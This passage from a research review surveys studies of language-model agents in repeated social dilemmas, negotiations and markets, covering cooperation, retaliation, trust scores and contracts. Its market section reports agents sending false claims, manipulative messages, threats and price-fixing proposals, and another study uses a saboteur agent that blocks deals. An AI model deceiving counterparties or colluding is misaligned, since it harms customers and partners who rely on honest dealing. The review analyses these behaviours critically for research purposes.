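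To test whether looking ahead causes cooperation, researchers trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning that other models wrote in the public goods game. The next table shows its cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100 |
| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
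| Trust game | 34.8 | 100 |

A small model can therefore keep cooperating even when it sees a long history. Its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and coding tests changed little after the training, so the training does not seem to have damaged it in other ways.

The model may have learned to look ahead, or just to cooperate. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning and ignored the moves, but 98 per cent of the examples chosen for this style ended in cooperation anyway. Against the simpler explanation, they cite the games the model had not trained on, and state that the labels for the moves in the prisoner's dilemma never appeared in the training examples. The paper's appendix contradicts the claim about labels, since it lists A0 as the cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, as in the public goods game. Only the traveler's dilemma used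 a different label for cooperation, A3, so it provides the best evidence that the model learned more than a label. Results in that game were less stable, and 12 to 25 per cent of runs still collapsed into low claims at some history lengths.

The trained model played only against copies of itself. After training, the copies almost always cooperated in three of the games, so these tests don't show whether the model would still retaliate against a partner that kept defecting. A model that had learned to cooperate unconditionally would get the same results here but lose badly against a greedy partner. A few games against a script that always defects would show whether the trained model retaliates.

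### A population that can move away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found a decline at much shorter history lengths. They placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a flat surface for 500 steps. In each step, every agent chose whether to cooperate and where to move, then played the prisoner's dilemma with all the agents near its new position. The closer two agents were, the more their game counted. An agent could see each neighbour's current strategy and up to three past encounters with that neighbour.

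In the main experiment, the prompt also gave each agent a personality, described by scores for five traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism. The table shows the average cooperation rate, in per cent.

| Past encounters shown | With personalities | Without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 96.2 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 83.4 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 50.9 |

In *The Memory Curse*, by contrast, the first round of history usually raised cooperation. One reason for the difference may be that agents in the swarm knew whether each neighbour was cooperating at that moment, even without any history. They already had much of the information that a tit-for-tat player needs, and the history mainly added earlier defections.

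Defections were common. About half the agents began as defectors, and after every step the program flipped 3 per cent of the agents' choices at random. An agent with 17 or 18 neighbours, the average when no history was shown, would see at least one of them switch by accident in about two out of five steps. Agents shown a longer history could see more of these accidental switches at once.

Agents could also punish a neighbour by leaving, which a partner in a two-player division game cannot do. Defectors in this game lose points when they meet each other, so moving apart protects them. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 with no history to 2.5 with a history of three encounters.

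Hishiki and colleagues then measured the emotional tone of agents' sentences about the past, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average fell from +0.60 with no history to −0.24 with a history of three encounters. In the first 30 steps, the averages were already +0.49 and −0.09, which the researchers take as a sign that the model interprets longer records more negatively. But even by step 30, agents with longer records may have had more bad experiences to describe. Separating the model's interpretation from what had happened would require showing it different lengths of the same record.

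Agents shown one encounter cooperated 26.0 per cent of the time when they had personalities and 83.4 per cent when they did not. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few agents with disagreeable or anxious personalities started the distrust, which then persisted when agents saw longer records.

The layout of a personality description can matter as much as the length of the record. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same strategic, payoff-maximising personality as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two of these layouts produced cooperation rates 76 percentage points apart, while the gap for another leading model was 1 point. A finding about history length may therefore depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

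### People with up to four rounds of history

*The Memory Curse* compares its results with those of an experiment on people, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Researchers cannot easily limit what people remember, so Ma and colleagues kept 368 students from recognising each other. In each of 150 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a student played an anonymous partner from a group of eight. The screen showed how the two had acted in their last zero to four meetings with each other, depending on the session.

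Over the last 70 rounds, students who saw two past meetings cooperated most, at a rate of about 60 per cent. Those who saw four cooperated significantly less. By the end, cooperation had risen above 50 per cent in every session where students saw any history, but was about 10 per cent among those who saw none.

*The Memory Curse* overstates this finding by summarising it as evidence that people with very long memories become overwhelmed by noise and hold grudges. Four meetings is a short history, and students who saw four still cooperated far more than those who saw none.

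The students' choices suggest that seeing a longer record made them less likely to defect after uninterrupted cooperation, but also less likely to try cooperating after uninterrupted defection. In the second case, students who saw only one past meeting were more likely to try cooperating than those who saw two, three or four.

Ma and colleagues fitted a formula for the chance that a conditional cooperator, the most common type of student, cooperates with another of the same type:

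chance of cooperating = s^(0.0969 × L) × (1 − 0.3001^L)

Here L is the number of past meetings shown and s is the share of them in which the partner cooperated. Showing four meetings instead of two raises the chance from about 91 to 99 per cent if the partner always cooperated, but lowers it from about 80 to 76 per cent if the partner cooperated half the time.

The models responded to invented histories in the same pattern, but more extremely. Long friendly records raised their cooperation, and long hostile ones nearly ended it. But the students changed partners every round and met each one only about 20 times, so their experience was very different from that of two agents paired for 500 rounds.

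### What carries over to dividing a sum

The traveler's dilemma is the game most like dividing a sum among the four in *The Memory Curse*, because both players name an amount and the outcome depends on how the two amounts compare. Each player receives the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, 2 points pass from the player who claimed more to the one who claimed less. If one player claims 5, the other earns 5 by also claiming 5, but earns 6 by claiming 4, which leaves the first player with 2.

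The researchers counted only claims of 5 as cooperation. A comparison with average earnings per round shows that this exaggerates some of the declines.

| Model | Cooperation, 2 rounds | Cooperation, 80 rounds | Earnings, 2 rounds | Earnings, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.8% | 12.6% | 4.77 | 2.43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.3% | 35.3% | 4.47 | 3.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9% | 8.0% | 4.85 | 3.97 |
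| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 16.6% | 3.10 | 3.09 |

GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation did collapse, because two players who both make the lowest claim earn 2 each. But Qwen's agents seem to have mostly settled on claims of 4 and kept more than four-fifths of their earnings. Mistral-7B's earnings hardly changed. A division experiment that counted only demands of exactly half could mislead in the same way, since two agents that always ask for 45 of 100 points leave little unclaimed and never conflict.

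Retaliation also works differently in the two games. If a player in the traveler's dilemma expects its partner to claim 4, staying at 5 earns it 2, while undercutting with a claim of 3 earns it 5. A long record of hostile claims therefore gives it a good reason to be hostile too. If the partner in the Nash demand game has repeatedly demanded 60, a player that wants to protect itself has a reason to ask for 40. Longer histories might therefore lead to more yielding in that game, even in models that retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma.

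Longer histories could also make an unequal split harder to change. An agent that sees 20 rounds split 60 and 40 has more evidence that the next round will go the same way than an agent that sees only a few such rounds.

Very short records cause a different problem. A player that plans to hold out for three rounds before yielding needs to know how many rounds it has already held out. With only one round of history, it cannot tell whether a blocked split is the first or the tenth, so it might resist for the whole game, or yield to a partner that had asked for too much only once.

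These are predictions, because neither *The Memory Curse* nor Hishiki and colleagues used a division game. Affonso, Guo, and Potter and colleagues used one, but none compared records of different lengths. The closest test is Yao, Zou and Hawkins's shared-stock game, in which pairs repeated a poor allocation less often when one agent's memory was wiped. It is unclear whether anyone has varied the length of the record in a Nash demand or ultimatum game, or replaced the full record with a summary.

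*The Memory Curse* and Hishiki and colleagues propose summaries or written impressions as future work, but a summary could make forgiveness harder. Suppose it states that the partner asked for 60 in six of the last 20 rounds and for 50 in the rest. The partner may have been greedy for the first six rounds and fair since, so that a demand of 50 would avoid further conflict. Or it may have turned greedy six rounds ago, and the agent has to decide whether to hold out or yield. The summary is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot base forgiveness on a partner's return to fair demands unless it also sees the most recent rounds.

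## Repeated negotiation in conversation and simulated markets

In most of the experiments so far, two agents exchanged little more than one move a round. Agents that negotiate for a person or a company can also talk, trade several goods and deal with many partners. They can promise or threaten before they act, and punish a partner by trading with someone else. But offences are harder to recognise in these settings, because an agent may make a large claim out of greed, by mistake or out of need.

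### Haggling with one partner twenty times

Haggling over a price also divides a sum. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a seller whose item cost 43 to produce negotiate with a buyer who could pay up to 63, so any deal splits a surplus of 20. At 53 each side gains 10, at 58 the seller gains 15 and the buyer 5, and without a deal both get nothing. Neither side knows the other's limit, so a seller who receives an offer of 48 cannot tell that the buyer is trying to keep three-quarters of the surplus.

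Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times in a row, with up to ten turns each time. Both agents had a record of all their earlier negotiations. Each side was given one of seven prompts, including "fairness valuing" and "Tit-for-tat", and all 49 combinations were tested. No prompt was the best choice against every opponent. In most combinations, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five, which the researchers interpret as a failure to adapt.

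Flat earnings have other explanations, though. Two agents that settle on 53 in the first negotiation and stay there would also show no improvement. Since every deal is worth 20 in total, one side can earn more only at the other's expense or by reaching a deal more often. Liu and colleagues controlled the roles, the prompts and the order of play, but they did not script any greedy offers, and they measured earnings rather than how agents responded to an offence.

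They then gave one agent a second model that learned to imitate the opponent from the record of past negotiations. Before each move, the agent drafted five candidate strategies, simulated each one against the imitation, and chose the one that earned the most. This raised earnings in both roles for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, while turning on a model's ordinary thinking mode helped less reliably. The imitation became more accurate as the record grew, so the earlier negotiations did contain useful information that the models had trouble using without help.

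An agent that adapts in this way will not necessarily reciprocate. If its partner gives in to low offers, it profits most by continuing to make them. It would make fairer offers only if the imitation predicted that the partner would retaliate or walk away.

### Equal splits and turn-taking

When agents divide several goods, equal shares may suit neither agent, as with the hats, books and balls. Yao and colleagues looked for equal splits in their shared-stock game, where agents talk before they buy. Both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The published results for each pairing imply that about 48 per cent of all rounds fell short of the best joint result, if overdrawn rounds are included. On that count, equal splits fell short about as often as other divisions, so an equal split was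 not a sign of a good bargain.

Many of the equal splits seem to have been a fallback for agents that did not know what their partner needed. In a further 120 games, the researchers showed Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects before they talked, and suboptimal equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent of rounds. This information would probably have had less effect if the agents had been repaying each other's earlier fairness.

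Taking turns would be a clearer form of reciprocity, since one agent accepts less now and its partner accepts less next time. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3 per cent of the time, and it changed every round in only 2.2 per cent of four-round games. Models can still propose such an exchange. In *SCARCE* (2026), where coding agents bid for slots, one agent offers to raise its bid in a future round in return for flexibility now. This single example does not show whether agents keep such promises.

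Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the conversations in the shared-stock game, and found an abandoned agreement in 41.7 per cent of overdrawn rounds. Some agents proposed a split, then worked out their purchase without referring to it. Others went back on a plan once they noticed a purchase that would earn them more. The partner cannot read the other agent's private reasoning, so it cannot tell these cases apart and may retaliate against an agent that only overlooked the agreement.

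The agents seldom made threats, which appeared in 2.4 per cent of rounds, compared with 17.4 per cent for appeals to fairness.

The researchers varied how far the agents' interests conflicted, whether the projects changed, and whether one agent lost its memory after each round. The memory loss lowered the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with it. The researchers counted equal splits, turn-taking and broken promises afterwards, so the causes of these patterns are less certain.

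### Trust carried into the next negotiation

Agents can also carry forward a judgement of each partner instead of a record of its moves. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with five parties who negotiated 20 projects one after another. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a proposal needed four of the five votes to pass.

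After each game, the agents read the transcript and gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. Only these scores carried over to the next game. In two of the three scoring methods, the new score was 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of a rating for the latest game. If a party with a score of 0.8 gets a rating of 0 once, its score drops to 0.56. With ratings of 0.8 from then on, it regains about half the loss in two games. The formula therefore builds in gradual forgiveness, but only once the party behaves well again.

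Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In their main setting, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. But when agents received the scores without advice on how to use them, agreement did not rise significantly in any condition.

The voting rule helps explain why. If the saboteur votes against a proposal, it passes only if all four honest parties accept it. In the main setting, two of the four were "hard bargainers", told to hold out for more than their minimum. Often, one of them rejected a deal that every honest party could have accepted, and its vote and the saboteur's together blocked the deal. Such near misses occurred in around 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The agent holding out recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its vote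 was decisive. Some agents instead assumed the deal was already lost because they expected the saboteur to reject it.

When a proposal met their own minimum, agents accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often if it came from a party they trusted than if it came from one they distrusted. Rejecting an acceptable offer from a distrusted party resembles a rejection in the ultimatum game, but it could not punish the saboteur, who gained whenever a deal failed. Distrust was useful only if it led the other four parties to agree among themselves.

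More explicit guidance on how to use the scores changed Grok's results greatly. The table shows Grok's results in a second setting, with one hard bargainer. The ranges cover the three scoring methods.

| What the Grok agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Their own scores, without guidance | 35.5–45.0% |
| The same scores, with guidance | 61.5–66.0% |
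| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with guidance | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 55.5% |

The second and third rows use the same scores, so the gain between them must come from the guidance. The guidance also needed informative scores to work well, since giving everyone 0.5 produced far less agreement. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the same comparison gave gains of only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini benefited less from guidance, and usually ignored or overrode its trust scores when it cast a deciding vote against a deal.

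These comparisons are controlled, because the projects and the order of proposers were the same in every condition. The explanation for the near misses has weaker support, because it relies on the agents' written reasoning. The saboteur never changed its behavior, so the experiment shows how agents treat a persistent opponent, but not whether they would forgive one that returned to fair play.

### Fixed partners, changing partners and contracts

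An agent with many partners may never meet an offender again, so any punishment has to come from others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with a fixed partner and with two kinds of binding agreement. They tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma, and told every agent to maximise its own points.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the prompt showed the last three rounds. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

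| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no further rules | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partner every round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner every round, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

With changing partners, the agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Partners lacked a record only in the first round, so this difference may reflect a decline in cooperation as play went on rather than a response to the partner's record.

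An agent with a new partner also has to judge whether that partner's past defection was an offence or a deserved punishment. Cooperation was lower when agents saw the records of the partner's past partners, even though those records should help them judge. In additional tests with the prisoner's dilemma, shorter records improved cooperation with changing partners but made little difference with a fixed one. Those tests compared records of only two to four rounds, much shorter than the longest in *The Memory Curse*.

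The mediator and the contract do not rely on later punishment. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. Under a contract that makes a lone defector give its partner 2 points, the defector keeps only 1, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. The partner ends up with 2, so it has no loss to retaliate for. When agents divide 100 points, a similar contract could make anyone who receives more than 50 hand over the excess.

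A mediator chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, according to a plan that everyone knows. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Retaliation happens in the same round, so nobody has to remember an offence or decide when to forgive it. In the experiment, the agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. One well-designed proposal was often enough, but the arrangement works only if someone can enforce the result.

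Part of the gap between repetition and contracts came from the mix of models. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less. The average payoff with a fixed partner then rose from 0.59 to 0.99, almost the same as with contracts. This suggests that direct reciprocity can work well among some of these models, though it often failed when every model met every other.

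The comparison between arrangements is controlled and averaged over many pairings, with three runs each. The rates of response to a partner's last move come from unscripted play in those games, so they also depend on which partners the agents met.

### Replies to misconduct in a simulated market

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied agents with far more freedom. In each of 20 simulations, a group of agents, usually four, ran competing vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. The agents set prices, bought stock, sent each other private emails, and could transfer money or goods. Their instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

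The researchers classified 2,583 emails from 13 models. They called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to collude, for instance by fixing prices. A language model judged the text, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They found that 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned.

An agent was more likely to send a counterparty a misaligned email if at least one of the last five emails it had received from that counterparty was misaligned. The odds ratio was 1.65, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.18. If 10 per cent of replies were misaligned after five clean emails, this ratio would imply about 15.5 per cent after at least one misaligned email.

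Some agents may send and attract more misaligned emails throughout a simulation, which would produce this pattern even if no agent reacted to another. Li and colleagues therefore ran a stricter analysis that compared each agent only with itself in the same simulation. The odds ratio fell to 1.39 (interval 1.02 to 1.91). In the example, the chance would rise from 10 to about 13.4 per cent.

An agent's own earlier misconduct predicted whether its next email would be misaligned about as well as its counterparty's misconduct did, with odds ratios of 1.64 and 1.63. This resembles the mix of persistence and reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. However, misconduct declined over time rather than escalating, with the odds that an email was misaligned falling by about a tenth every 30 simulated days.

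A misaligned reply also may not be retaliation. About 21 per cent of the misaligned emails involved collusion, and an agent that accepts an offer to fix prices is cooperating with the sender at the customers' expense. About another 65 per cent were false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. Two agents that disagree about a delivery may both send false accounts of it because their records are poor. In the 131 cases where the main judge could examine the reasoning behind a false claim, it found no explicit intention to mislead.

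A counterparty's false claim in the market, unlike a scripted defection, may be a response to something the agent did earlier, or the claim and the agent's reply may both result from the same dispute. Li and colleagues controlled the rules and the mix of models but not the offences, and they make no claim about cause. A stronger test would randomly send agents either a false claim or an accurate one and compare their replies.

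*Diagon* (2026) reports more constructive behaviour in a simulated labour market, where agents post jobs and do work for one another. Reciprocal trading pairs became far more common than chance would produce, and agents with better records of paying for work tended to end richer. These results are also observational. Paying well may attract better partners, but richer agents can also pay in full more easily. Still, an agent in such a market can punish an underpaying partner by working for someone else, and may lose far less by doing so than a player with only one partner loses by blocking a split.

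### Evidence from deployed agents

All of these studies used simulated negotiations. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), which examines how a user's presence affects an agent's negotiating behaviour, also involved no real-world deployment. Sarker and colleagues mention that companies already automate some supplier negotiations, but they present no data from such systems. The article they cite, about Walmart, is from 2022 and predates all the models tested here.

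There are no known field data on how deployed agents respond to a greedy partner, although companies that run such agents may have records of each offer and reply.
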